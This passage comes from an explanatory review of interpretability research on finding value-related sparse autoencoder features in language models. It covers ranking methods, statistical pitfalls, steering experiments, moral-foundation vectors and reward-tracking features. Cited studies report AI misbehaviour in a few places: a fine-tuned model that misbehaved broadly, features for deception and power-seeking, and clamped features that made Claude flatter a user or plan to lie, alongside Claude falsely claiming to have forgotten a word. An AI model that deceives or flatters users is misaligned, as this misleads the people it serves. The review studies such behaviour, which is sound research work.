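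Some differences between the two sets remain even with this design. Theft is more serious than a swimsuit, so a feature for severity would also separate them. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) narrows the possibilities with extra control pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and standards of evidence, all ending in the words "is morally". A feature that responds to bad manners and bad reasoning as well as to cruelty probably represents the breaking of norms in general, while one that responds wherever "morally" appears represents just the word. Good controls are hard to write, though. The two versions had the same number of tokens in 64% of the moral pairs but only 15% of the control pairs, so length could still explain part of a feature's response.

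The right contrast also depends on the kind of value. For a value concept, scenarios like the wedding pair are enough. For an evaluative representation, the wording has to stay fixed while the evaluation changes. For a motivating value, the contrast has to involve choices the model itself makes. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied an OpenAI model that had learned to give inaccurate health advice and then misbehaved more widely. They ran the same prompts many times and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one acceptable answer and one unacceptable one. Because both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, the prompt's topic and tone cannot explain the difference between them.

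Researchers must also decide where in each text to measure feature strength. Yu and colleagues used the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole scenario. Measuring only there misses features that are active only on a word in the middle, such as "steals". Taking each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text catches them, but makes the ranking more sensitive to single words.

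### Four ways to rank the features

The quickest method is to search the feature labels for words such as "fairness" or "wrongdoing". This needs no contrasting texts, but the results depend on the wording of the search. A search for "fairness" may miss a feature labelled "equal treatment", and *ConceptViz* (2025) notes that searches for a concept are often vague and need rephrasing.

The labels can also be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature for the word "Hates" in film titles whose public label was "third-person singular verbs". In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a feature for phrases such as "rather than" had a label about technical terms. Even an accurate label can leave out an odd exception. An expert in the *DECODE* (2026) study found one feature for the word "state" and another for words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford",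 but not "state". The expert noticed the exception only when reading the two features side by side.

Researchers can avoid labels by comparing how active each feature is on the two sets of texts, A and B:

Δ_i = mean of f_i on A − mean of f_i on B

Some features have much larger activations than others, so it helps to divide Δ_i by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how much its activation normally varies. A feature that averages 2.0 on A and 1.0 on B, with a standard deviation of 4, scores 0.25. One that averages 0.3 on A and 0.1 on B, with a standard deviation of 0.2, scores 1.0 and ranks higher.

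This method misses concepts that the dictionary has split among several features, each too rarely active to score well. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested whether the top 100 features by such scores were the best 100 for steering. They made 32 sets, each with the top 50 features and another 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets steered the model better than the original top 100.

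A third ranking, which Yu and colleagues used, compares each feature's decoder direction d_i with the mean-difference vector v between the two sets:

cos(d_i, v) = (d_i · v) / ‖v‖

(The length of d_i is one, so it drops out.) The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Since each activation is roughly the sum of its active features' directions, v is roughly the sum of all the directions d_j, each multiplied by its Δ_j. This gives

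d_i · v ≈ Δ_i + Σ_{j≠i} Δ_j (d_i · d_j)

A feature can therefore score well because its direction resembles those of other features. If feature 1 has Δ = 2, and feature 2 is inactive on every text but its direction has a dot product of 0.8 with feature 1's, then feature 1 still adds 1.6 to feature 2's score. This can help find the fragments of a split concept, but it can also give high ranks to features that play no part in how the model processes these texts.

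None of these methods takes the model's choices into account. Attribution does, by estimating how much each feature contributed to one. Let m be the logit gap between two options, where a logit is the score that a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. The gradient ∇_h m lists how fast m rises as each number in the activation h increases. The attribution of feature i is

f_i (d_i · ∇_h m)

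This is the feature's strength multiplied by the effect of each unit of strength on the gap m, so it estimates how far m would fall if we removed the feature. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient needed for every feature in the dictionary.

Suppose a customer has just asked the sales assistant whether the laptop has any known faults. Let m be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", and suppose m = 0.6, so the assistant leans towards disclosure. Using invented numbers in two dimensions, let ∇_h m = (1, −0.5).

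| Feature | Strength f_i | Decoder direction d_i | d_i · ∇_h m | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product faults | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lying | 1 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sales talk | 2 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Confession | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.1 | 0 |

"Product faults" is the most active feature, but "lying" contributes more to the choice. Removing "lying" should lower m from 0.6 to about −0.4 and change the answer to "No". "Confession" would have the largest effect per unit of activation, but it is inactive, so it contributed nothing. Dupre la Tour and Mossing draw the same distinction between the gradient alone, which identifies features that could best push the model towards an answer, and attribution, which identifies those that did. Their formula measures each activation from its average over many prompts instead of from zero, so a feature counts only as far as it departs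 from its usual level.

Attribution can mislead because it assumes the gradient stays constant while the feature's strength changes. If two features are each enough to make the model disclose the fault, removing either one changes little, and both get low scores. Attribution also picks out features that affect the answer for reasons unrelated to values, such as one that promotes "Yes" after any question. A researcher can detect these by rewording the question so that the honest answer becomes "No".

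Dupre la Tour and Mossing took a dictionary of about 2 million features and subtracted each feature's attribution to acceptable answers from its attribution to unacceptable ones. They compared the 100 features with the largest differences with 100 chosen by difference in activation. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer a model towards or away from misbehaviour. The comparison is imperfect because the activation ranking was based on differences between two models, while the attribution ranking was based on differences between answers from one model.

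### Features that pass by chance

A ranking always has a top 100, even if the dictionary contains nothing relevant. A statistical test seems to solve this by keeping only features whose difference is too large to be a likely accident. But suppose the researcher tests all 65,536 features at a false-positive rate of 0.001, so that an irrelevant feature has one chance in a thousand of passing. If none of them has any connection with morality, about 66 will pass anyway:

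65,536 × 0.001 ≈ 66

If the dictionary also contains 40 relevant features and the test detects 30 of them, the researcher gets about 96 candidates, more than two-thirds of which are false positives. Searching several layers increases the number of false positives. At the same rate, testing every layer of a small model with 26 layers and 16,384 features per layer would produce about 426.

A strict correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, each feature would have to pass at 0.05 / 65,536, which is less than one in a million, and weak but relevant features would fail. A common compromise is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected features. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the N features from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a difference at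 least as large by chance) and selects all features up to the last rank r at which the p-value is at most r/N times the target rate. With a target of 0.1, the threshold at rank 100 is about 0.00015.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares each feature with an artificial copy that has the same statistical relations to the other features but no link of its own to the label. It keeps only features that predict the label clearly better than their copies do. Of 512 highly active features in a small model, 129 passed as relevant to whether a text was positive or negative. The target false discovery rate was 10%, so about 13 of the 129 could still be false. The guarantee on that rate also relies on approximating the activations with a bell curve, which fits sparse features poorly.

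Testing the candidates on new texts is simpler. Of the 66 accidental features, only about three would pass again at a rate of 0.05, while most of the relevant ones should. New texts also give a fairer estimate of how strongly each feature responds. Features rank highly partly because of random variation, so their scores on the texts used for selection are too high. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* treats all its estimates on the selection pairs as inflated for this reason and tests the chosen features on unseen pairs. The researcher should set the new texts aside before the search begins and not use them to choose between ranking methods.

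### Cue words and counterexamples

Statistical corrections cannot remove a feature that responds consistently to the wrong thing. If every moral scenario mentions a victim, a feature for victims will also pass a test on new scenarios written the same way.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that sparsity itself favours features that respond to cue words. Suppose a behaviour always comes with one cue word, which adds a component of length 2 to the activation along a single direction. The rest of the behaviour varies from text to text and adds a component of the same length, spread evenly over 100 directions at 0.2 each. With λ = 0.5, the L1 penalty lowers each feature's strength by 0.25, but never below zero. The cue keeps a strength of 1.75, and the other 100 features drop to zero. In the same way, a value such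 as loyalty, which people can honour or betray in many ways, could be missing from the features while the word "traitor" still has one.

Ma and colleagues tested whether features that were more active on written reasoning than on ordinary web text were responding to particular words rather than to reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the top 100 features and inserted a few of the words that activated each one into text with no reasoning in it. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. The upper figure probably overstates the problem, because it includes small effects and each feature was scored by whichever way of inserting words worked best. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features showed large effects.

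They then gave 248 of the remaining features to another language model, which had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples: texts without reasoning that strongly activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that barely activated it. Every feature failed. A search this persistent might also reject some sound features, and many features might still represent reasoning jointly. But the same two tests are easy to apply to values. A researcher could insert "to be honest" into a recipe, or describe a betrayal without using any word for it, and check whether the feature's response fits its label.

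Reading the passages that activate a feature most strongly can suggest which counterexamples to try. For each candidate feature, Yu and colleagues ran 50,000 general web documents through the model and took the 64 tokens on either side of the feature's peak activation in the top documents. A language model summarised what the passages had in common, and people checked the summaries. Because these passages come from outside the contrasting texts, they can show, for example, that a supposed feature for cruelty is most active on veterinary advice.

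### Features that respond and features that act

A feature can pass all these tests and still have little effect on the model's output, because later layers may make little use of its decoder direction.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that correlations, differences in mean activation and probe weights cannot in general determine even the direction of an intervention's effect. In an example like the one it uses, two quantities inside a model always take the same value in ordinary text, but only the second affects the output. A probe trained on the first predicts the output perfectly, but changing the first alone does nothing. More ordinary text would not reveal this, because the two would still match. The gradient can determine the direction of the effect, at least for small changes, because it comes from the model's own computation.

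Their experiments on four models show that the gap matters in practice. When they ablated single features, gradient-based predictions got the direction of the effect right in 91% to 97% of the cases with any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from probes. Many of the probes' predictions failed because the probe used only the last token, while the feature was active only on earlier ones. On new prompts, ablating groups of up to ten features chosen by attribution also had larger effects than ablating groups chosen by correlation, in every task and model tested. The gradient still predicted effects well when they steered with a feature at up to its highest natural strength, but usually failed at five times that strength. The tasks were mostly factual recall, word puzzles and arithmetic, so the percentages may differ for values.

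Researchers can also study what a feature does without running any text, by multiplying its weights with those of the language model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, make three such comparisons:

- The feature's encoder weights times the model's token embeddings show which input tokens tend to activate it.
- Its decoder direction times the matrix that produces the logits shows which output tokens it promotes.
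- Its decoder direction times the weights of the next attention layer shows how it affects which earlier tokens the model draws on.

In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features promoted a clear group of related tokens, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". To check that these features affected the model's output, Liu and Deng ablated some of them and, for comparison, others of similar size that promoted no clear group. The features with a clear group had the larger effect on their top token in at least 88% of comparisons. However, a feature for honesty might not promote words like "honest". It might instead make the model attend to the engineer's report, which would show up only in the comparison with the attention layer.

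In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each feature one score for how it responds to input and another for how it affects output. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they greatly strengthen the feature while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens becomes. One feature that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and steering with it produced either no change or endless repetition of "school". Another had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write fluently about hair.

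Few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical of the first half of the model, and high output scores were typical of the last third. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective on a standard benchmark. In a search for value-related features, this filter could discard too many, because features in the middle layers, where researchers often look for abstract concepts, scored low on both measures.

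Even a feature with a large effect may not have the same effect in every context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and found that the resulting changes in the logits rarely lined up along one direction. This is a problem for attribution scores averaged over many prompts. A feature for wrongdoing might push the model towards "No" when the question is "Is this acceptable?" and towards "Yes" when it is "Is this wrong?". The average would be close to zero, although the feature matters in both cases.

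No single score seems to work best for both detecting a concept and changing the model's output. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) built directions for concepts chosen in advance and compared them across 15 tasks and ten models. Activation-based directions were best at detecting a concept, and gradient-based ones were best at changing the output. Someone who wants a monitor for lies should therefore rank features differently from someone who wants to know why the model lied.

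### Testing candidates in stages

Intervening on every feature in a dictionary is too slow, so researchers usually rank the features first and intervene only on the highest-ranked ones. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) ranked features by how differently they responded to negated and ordinary sentences, then steered with the top ten from each promising layer, one at a time. Only a small fraction of these strongly controlled negation. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, picked the feature in each layer whose activity best predicted success at a task, and kept it only if steering with it improved results. In one Llama model, 27 of 31 candidates passed this test for refusing harmful requests, but only 5 of 31 passed for a difficult multiple-choice exam. They also repeated the procedure with shuffled labels and with random features, to confirm that the gains came from how the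 features were selected and not from steering alone.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, organises the whole process into five stages:

1. Write down, before collecting data, what the feature should respond to and what result would count as failure.
2. Extract candidate features, with a sparse autoencoder or another method.
3. Ablate or steer with each candidate and check that the output changes as predicted.
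4. Repeat the tests with new content, new wording and, if possible, a retrained model.
5. Measure false alarms and missed cases in the setting where the feature will be used.

He tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a pen to", where the right continuation is "Mary". For each of 16 names, he found a feature that was far more active when that name was the answer. Removing such a feature lowered the logit gap between the right and wrong names, which started at about 3.8, by 0.67 on average, and had almost no effect on sentences about other people.

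Removing 15 of the features together left the model correct on 98% of sentences. Munigety concludes that the model has other ways to find the name. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because each feature mostly concerns one name, so removing 15 may remove only one or two that matter to any given sentence.

Among the ten features he examined most closely, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten features, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in ten. Still, the result does not support the common practice of presenting the most selective feature as the most important.

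In the fourth and most informative stage, Munigety reworded the sentences ("it was John who handed a pen to"). All ten features remained strongly active on their own names, and each still perfectly separated sentences where its name was the answer from sentences without that name. But the average effect of removing them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. With names that had not been used in the search, none of the ten was the most active feature, and three others were most active instead. A list of honesty features drawn from one set of scenarios could be incomplete in the same way, which is a good reason to repeat the search on a second set written by somebody else.

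## What value-related features have been found?

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published an early catalogue of features related to values and safety in a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They searched their dictionaries and found features for deception, sycophantic praise, gender bias, racist abuse and several aspects of seeking power, including manipulation, coups, and hiding one's strength until the right moment. Many of the passages that activated these features were about people rather than AI. For example, a feature for treacherous turns was active on a passage about bait-and-switch tactics in a company takeover.

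The researchers also clamped some features, fixing each at a chosen strength while the model ran. With the feature for sycophantic praise at five times its highest observed strength, Claude effusively praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". With a secrecy feature at the same multiple, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. The researchers also asked Claude to forget a word. Claude normally claimed to have forgotten it, although a model of this kind can't forget a word on request. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty made it answer accurately.

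Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer much from the existence of these features, because a model can know about lies, and be capable of lying, without lying in practice. They also had not shown that any of the features were useful for safety. The catalogue is good evidence that the model represents concepts related to values. The forgetting test weakly suggests that one of these values motivates the model's behavior, since the honesty feature changed whether Claude told the truth, but the test used only one prompt.

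### Moral foundations in fourteen models

A catalogue of hand-picked examples reveals little about how a model organises its moral concepts. Yu and colleagues approached that question through Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human moral judgment draws on five partly separate concerns:

- **Care:** kindness and the suffering of others
- **Fairness:** justice, rights and cheating
- **Loyalty:** allegiance to a group and betrayal of it
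- **Authority:** respect for leaders and traditions
- **Sanctity:** purity and disgust

Moral Foundations Theory groups Care and Fairness as "individualizing" foundations, and Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity as "binding" ones. A rival, the Theory of Dyadic Morality, holds that moral judgments largely reduce to perceived harm. Studies of people often find several moral dimensions, but these are correlated, and their grouping varies between cultures.

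The 14 models were seven pairs of a base model and its assistant version, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Comparing the two models in a pair shows how post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, affects the moral representations.

The team used GPT-5 mini to expand the set of published vignettes to 1,325. Each vignette is a single sentence. One, for example, describes a teenager laughing at a stranger fumbling with groceries. Experts reviewed the new vignettes, and 39 participants rated a sample of old and new ones for moral wrongness. The average ratings were 3.45 and 3.31 on a five-point scale, which the team judged close enough to be equivalent.

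The five vectors are unlikely to be detecting unpleasant wording alone, because the Loyalty vignettes used more positive language than the social-norm vignettes, and the Authority vignettes used more negative language. The vignettes control less well for length. The social-norm vignettes averaged 11.9 words, and every moral category averaged more, up to 14.7 for Loyalty. This would affect the test on Reddit posts only if posts with moral labels also differed in length from the others.

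### How well the vectors separate moral posts

After projecting the Reddit posts onto each vector, Yu and colleagues compared the projections of posts labelled with a foundation with those of a non-moral baseline. They used the Wasserstein distance W₁, which is the average distance one would have to move the numbers in one set to turn it into the other. Dividing by the standard deviation within the sets, σ, makes the result comparable between models:

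separation = W₁ / σ

If baseline posts had projections of 1, 2 and 3, and labelled posts had 2, 3 and 4, each baseline projection would have to move by 1 to match the labelled set. The standard deviation within each set is also 1, so the separation would be 1.

In the seven base models, the separations for all 35 combinations of model and foundation were between 0.16 and 0.71. Authority had the highest median separation, at 0.39, and Loyalty the lowest, at 0.24. Base models are trained only to predict text, so these distinctions must come from human writing rather than from training to be a well-behaved assistant.

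The separations are modest, however. The team also measured the probability that a randomly chosen labelled post has a larger projection than a randomly chosen baseline post, which would be 50% if the vector carried no information. The median was 61% for Authority and 56% for Loyalty. Even these figures are probably a little high, because the team used the best layer for each combination and chose it using the same posts. The paper describes the moral axes as "highly separable", which is too strong for these results.

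The evidence for five separate foundations is also mixed. Yu and colleagues measured how well 14 models separated posts about one foundation from posts about another. Loyalty and Authority were close together in all 14, with separations of 0.06 to 0.27. Fairness was closer to Authority than to Care in 12 models, contrary to the theory's grouping, and Sanctity stood apart from the rest in 12. In the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, the separation was 0.82 between Sanctity and Authority but 0.07 between Loyalty and Authority. The results look more like three clusters than five, with Care and Sanctity each on their own and Fairness, Loyalty and Authority grouped together. This is evidence against a single dimension of harm, but it also means that a "loyalty" vector may largely be an "authority" vector.

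Post-training changed these representations differently in each model family. It raised the separation for Care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and for Sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B, but lowered all five separations in Qwen2.5 7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. The comparison favours the base models because the team measured both versions at the base model's best layer. But even at their own best layers, the Qwen2.5 assistants usually had no higher separation than the base models.

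Post-training also made the vectors more consistent across layers in Llama 3.1 8B. Labelled posts should have larger projections than baseline posts, but they had smaller ones in 33% of layers in the base version and 4% in the assistant version. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rearranges moral distinctions the base model has already learned, and the results support this for the five foundations they tested.

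### The features behind each foundation

Sparse autoencoders were available for only four of the models: both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the Qwen2.5 7B assistant and the Qwen3 30B base model. At every fourth layer, the team selected, for each foundation, the ten features whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity with the foundation's vector. The similarity was highest in the middle layers of the Llama models and near the end of the Qwen models, and in Qwen2.5 it was also high near the beginning. A search limited to the middle layers, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet study, could therefore have missed the best matches in the Qwen models.

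Five experts in the theory checked every feature that the labelling model, GPT-5.1, had assigned to a foundation, and corrected about 8% of cases. The paper's main example is that Care in the Llama assistant splits into features for physical suffering and for emotional distress. The evidence for physical suffering is clear, because one feature is most active on graphic accounts of atrocities and of animals dying in pain. But the paper's results table lists the feature cited for emotional distress under Authority, with the label "organizational management systems, methods, and processes". The two features also come from different layers, and so from different dictionaries.

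Qwen2.5 provides better evidence for such a split. At layer 27, one Care feature responds to explanations of compassion and another to medical accounts of injury. Other assignments are doubtful, such as a feature for job titles like "assistant professor" under Authority and one for low-calorie food under Care. The team found no feature it could confidently assign to Loyalty and attributes this to searching only 50,000 documents. Another reason could be that Loyalty and Authority nearly overlap in these models.

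The labelled features are evidence that language models represent value concepts, often broad and topical ones. A feature that is active on reports of massacres may help the model recognise suffering, but these tests don't show whether how strongly it activates depends on how bad the model judges the suffering to be.

### Steering with ten features

Yu and colleagues then tested whether the features affect the model's answers to a moral questionnaire with ratings from one to five. They calculated the average rating from the probabilities the model assigned to the five ratings, rather than having it write an answer. For comparison, they first steered all 14 models with the mean-difference vectors, which the paper calls dense because they are not broken down into features. The steering strength, ρ, ranged from −0.2 to 0.2 as a fraction of the average activation length at the steered layer.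 In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose roughly linearly with ρ.

The slopes of these lines were often shallow. Post-training raised the slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama 3.1 8B, but even at 1.42, the strongest push (ρ = 0.2) adds only 0.28 points on the five-point scale. In the Qwen models, post-training made the vectors two to four times less effective.

To steer with features, the team added up the ten decoder directions d_i for a foundation and scaled the sum to length one:

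v = Σ d_i / ‖Σ d_i‖

This vector had a steeper slope than the dense one in 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation. The gains were most noticeable for Authority and Loyalty in the Llama assistant, where the dense vectors had little effect. Yu and colleagues infer that the features are "functional causal handles" on moral behaviour and give access to mechanisms that the dense vector averages out.

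That inference is weaker than the score of 17 out of 20 suggests, partly because the team chose the features for their similarity to the dense vector, so adding them up tends to recover that vector. Suppose the ten directions are at right angles to one another and each has a cosine of 0.2 with the dense vector. Their sum has a length of √10 and a dot product of 10 × 0.2 = 2 with the dense vector, so their cosine is 2/√10, or about 0.63. If the sum steers the model well, that may be because it approximates the dense vector and not because each feature is a separate moral mechanism. Steering with one feature at a time, or with ten features that are equally similar to the vector but have unrelated labels, would help distinguish these explanations.

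This does not explain why the features often did better than the dense vector, but the choice of layers might. The team steered with each method at the layer where it worked best on the questionnaire. Activations generally get longer in later layers, so the same ρ adds a longer vector there, and a method that works best in a later layer can have a steeper slope without being more effective per unit added. The layers could be far apart. In general-knowledge tests with Qwen2.5 7B, for example, the team applied the dense vector at layer 3 and the features at layer 16. A fair comparison would use the same layer for both.

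The features may also disturb the model more than the dense vector does. At ρ = −0.2, the Llama assistant's accuracy on the general knowledge test fell by 3.4 percentage points with the features and 0.6 with the dense vector. In the other three models with sparse autoencoders, accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points with the features. The team doesn't report how much a push of the same size in a random direction would have changed the scores.

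The steering experiment measured its outcome with a questionnaire, so it shows that the directions affect which values a model endorses when asked. This adds causal evidence that models represent value concepts and use them to answer questions about morality. It doesn't establish that the models have motivating values, since none of them had to give anything up or choose between actions.

### Schwartz's circle of values

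The vectors also affected answers based on a different theory, Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. As Han and colleagues summarise it, the theory describes ten motivational goals that shape behaviour and appear across cultures: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, have similar motivations and those on opposite sides tend to conflict.

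Under this arrangement, steering a model towards Care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. To test this, Yu and colleagues subtracted average activations on Authority vignettes from those on Care vignettes and steered along the difference. Across these four values and two broader groupings, 76% of the changes in the 14 models went in the predicted direction. The questionnaire scores were relative to each model's average rating, so a general tendency to give higher ratings cannot explain the result. But the broader groupings are built partly from the same four values, so the six outcomes are not independent tests. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only four models.

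*Steering Geometry* (2026) reports that steering vectors for individual values reproduce the theory's circle of values. Vectors for compatible values had high cosine similarities, and vectors for conflicting values had low or negative ones. This is evidence that models represent value concepts, but a model could learn this arrangement from how people write about values without having the motivations that the theory attributes to people.

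Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to one value when another changes, which the angle between two vectors also doesn't show. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, they used sparse autoencoder features in two small assistants, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. They took 17 values, including achievement, empathy, resilience and social cynicism, from ValueBench, a collection of psychological questionnaires. They used Schwartz's theory only to guide GPT-4o in drawing a reference diagram of how the values should influence one another.

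Kang and colleagues prompted the model to answer "according to your values" and increased the 25 most significant features on the tokens "your values", one at a time, by a factor of 100. They repeated this while the model played 100 invented people with different jobs and personalities, and once with no role. Each answer scored +1, −1 or 0 depending on whether it favoured the value in question. With one feature increased, Gemma stopped saying that it should continue until everything is perfect, and began to approve of hanging around doing nothing. Both changes lowered its score for achievement.

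The team used the Peter-Clark algorithm to build a causal graph from the data for the 2,525 combinations of role and feature. In this graph, arrows run from each value to those it appears to influence. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of values, then removes a link if the two values' scores are statistically independent once certain other values are held fixed. For example, it removes the link between empathy and resilience if they vary together only because positive coping influences both. The pattern of remaining links determines the direction of some arrows.

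Kang and colleagues tested the graph on 25 new roles and different questions. If steering changed a value, the values downstream of it in the graph should have changed too, and the rest should have stayed the same. The table gives the share that changed for the team's graph and for GPT-4o's.

| Model and method | Team's graph: downstream | Team's graph: others | GPT-4o's graph: downstream | GPT-4o's graph: others |
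|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |

The team's graph predicted the effects of features fairly well in Llama, where the values it marked as downstream changed much more often than others. In Gemma, the difference was only six percentage points. The values that GPT-4o's graph marked as downstream changed less often than the rest in every comparison.

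Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values are structured differently from human values. Their comparison cannot support this, because they fitted their own graph to the models' answers, so it should predict those models better than a graph made without those answers. They also asked 47 people which values cause which and got similar results, but people's opinions about causes do not measure how human values change together.

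The arrows are also open to doubt because, as the team acknowledges, a single feature may affect several values directly. For example, a feature that makes the model more cheerful could raise its scores for both positive coping and resilience, even if neither value influences the other. The algorithm has no separate variable for cheerfulness, so it could draw an arrow between the two values.

Steering with features was more selective than assigning roles. Steering with one feature changed about four of the 17 values on average, while assigning a role changed about 15 in Gemma and eight in Llama. Roughly one in five of the changed answers moved in the wrong direction.

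To check that each feature had similar effects on new roles and questions, the team compared the shares of roles in which it raised, lowered or did not change a value. The cosine similarity between the original and new shares usually averaged above 0.8 for a feature, but cosine similarity tends to be high when all the numbers are positive. For example, shares of 50%, 20% and 30% have a cosine similarity of about 0.82 with shares of 20%, 30% and 50%, although the most common effect in the first set is the least common in the second.

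In this study, some features changed answers in a consistent direction across many roles and questions, which is evidence of motivating values. That evidence is limited because the answers were only statements about how to live. The study provides little evidence about value concepts because the team selected features for their activity on two words and did not establish what else activates them.

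### Features that track reward

In reinforcement learning, "value" means the reward that an agent can expect in the future. The value of an action a in a situation s is written Q(s, a), and an agent can learn it by trial and error. After each step, the agent compares its old estimate with the reward r it has just received plus the value of the best action in the next situation, s′:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

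The difference δ is the reward-prediction error, also called the temporal difference error. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent then adds a fraction of δ, set by the learning rate, to its old estimate. Suppose it valued an action at 2, received no immediate reward, and reached a situation worth 5. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the new estimate is 2 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.5.

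*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) looked for these quantities in Llama 3 70B. In one game, the model chose left or right twice per round and received points only after the second choice. To do well, it had to learn which first choice led to the better options. Llama often found the best strategy within 30 rounds, using only the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. A simulated agent that learned using the formula above predicted Llama's choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards.

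The team trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the game at each of the model's 80 layers. At layer 34, one feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the simulated agent's prediction error, and its activation jumped when the rewards or rules changed unexpectedly. Setting this feature to zero made Llama play significantly worse and less like the simulated agent. Setting the layer's least correlated feature to zero did not make Llama's choices less like the agent's. This control is useful, but an unrelated feature with similar activity would be a fairer one, because zeroing a rarely active feature has little effect.

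In another task, Llama read the moves of agents learning to cross a five-by-five grid and predicted the next move. Replacing the true rewards with random ones made it worse at predicting the same moves, so it was using the rewards and not just copying a sequence. Zeroing four features with correlations of at least 0.75 significantly reduced its accuracy, while zeroing the control features had very little effect.

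Similar features appeared when there was no reward. Demircan and colleagues had Llama read a random walk through a network of linked words and predict the next word. One feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the error of a simulated agent learning which words it would visit later. Removing the feature that best matched this error lowered the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The model may therefore use such errors to learn about any sequence, with reward as a special case. The team cautions that its autoencoders were specific to each task, the match with the agents was imperfect, and it studied only one model.

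Of the three senses of value, these results best support an evaluative representation. Other features tracked the Q-values themselves, which change with the rewards even when the options keep the same names. The experiment in the first game also shows that the prediction-error feature affects choices, which the questionnaire studies could not show. But the prompt told Llama to collect points, so the feature helps it pursue a goal that someone else set. Similar mechanisms could help it win points in a game that rewarded helping people or one that rewarded cheating them.

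Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used probes instead of sparse autoencoders to look for value in a similar sense, the probability that the model's final answer will be correct. They found that fewer than 1% of the numbers in an activation were enough to predict it. In a Qwen2.5 7B model trained to reason, setting the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time reduced accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers tested. Removing random numbers instead had almost no effect. Removing the top 1% barely changed factual recall, which the team tested in only one layer.

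Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because some of the selected numbers may also be unusually large, so removing them could be harmful for other reasons. If the result holds, it supports the idea that the model represents how well its reasoning is going, though a model could be as confident in a workable plan for fraud as in a correct proof.

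## Can features reveal what a model was trained to pursue?

Researchers can also look for values in the process that trained the model. Once a language model can predict text, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. They train a reward model on these comparisons to score new answers, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Unintended preferences can enter at any of these steps. If people tend to pick the more confident of two answers, for example, the reward model may learn to give confident answers higher scores, and the finished model may sound confident even when its answers are unreliable. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study the comparisons, the reward model and the finished model.

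### What people's comparisons reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, analysed comparisons without looking inside a language model. They used a separate OpenAI model to turn each answer into a text embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a whole text, and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other:

e_Δ = e_A − e_B

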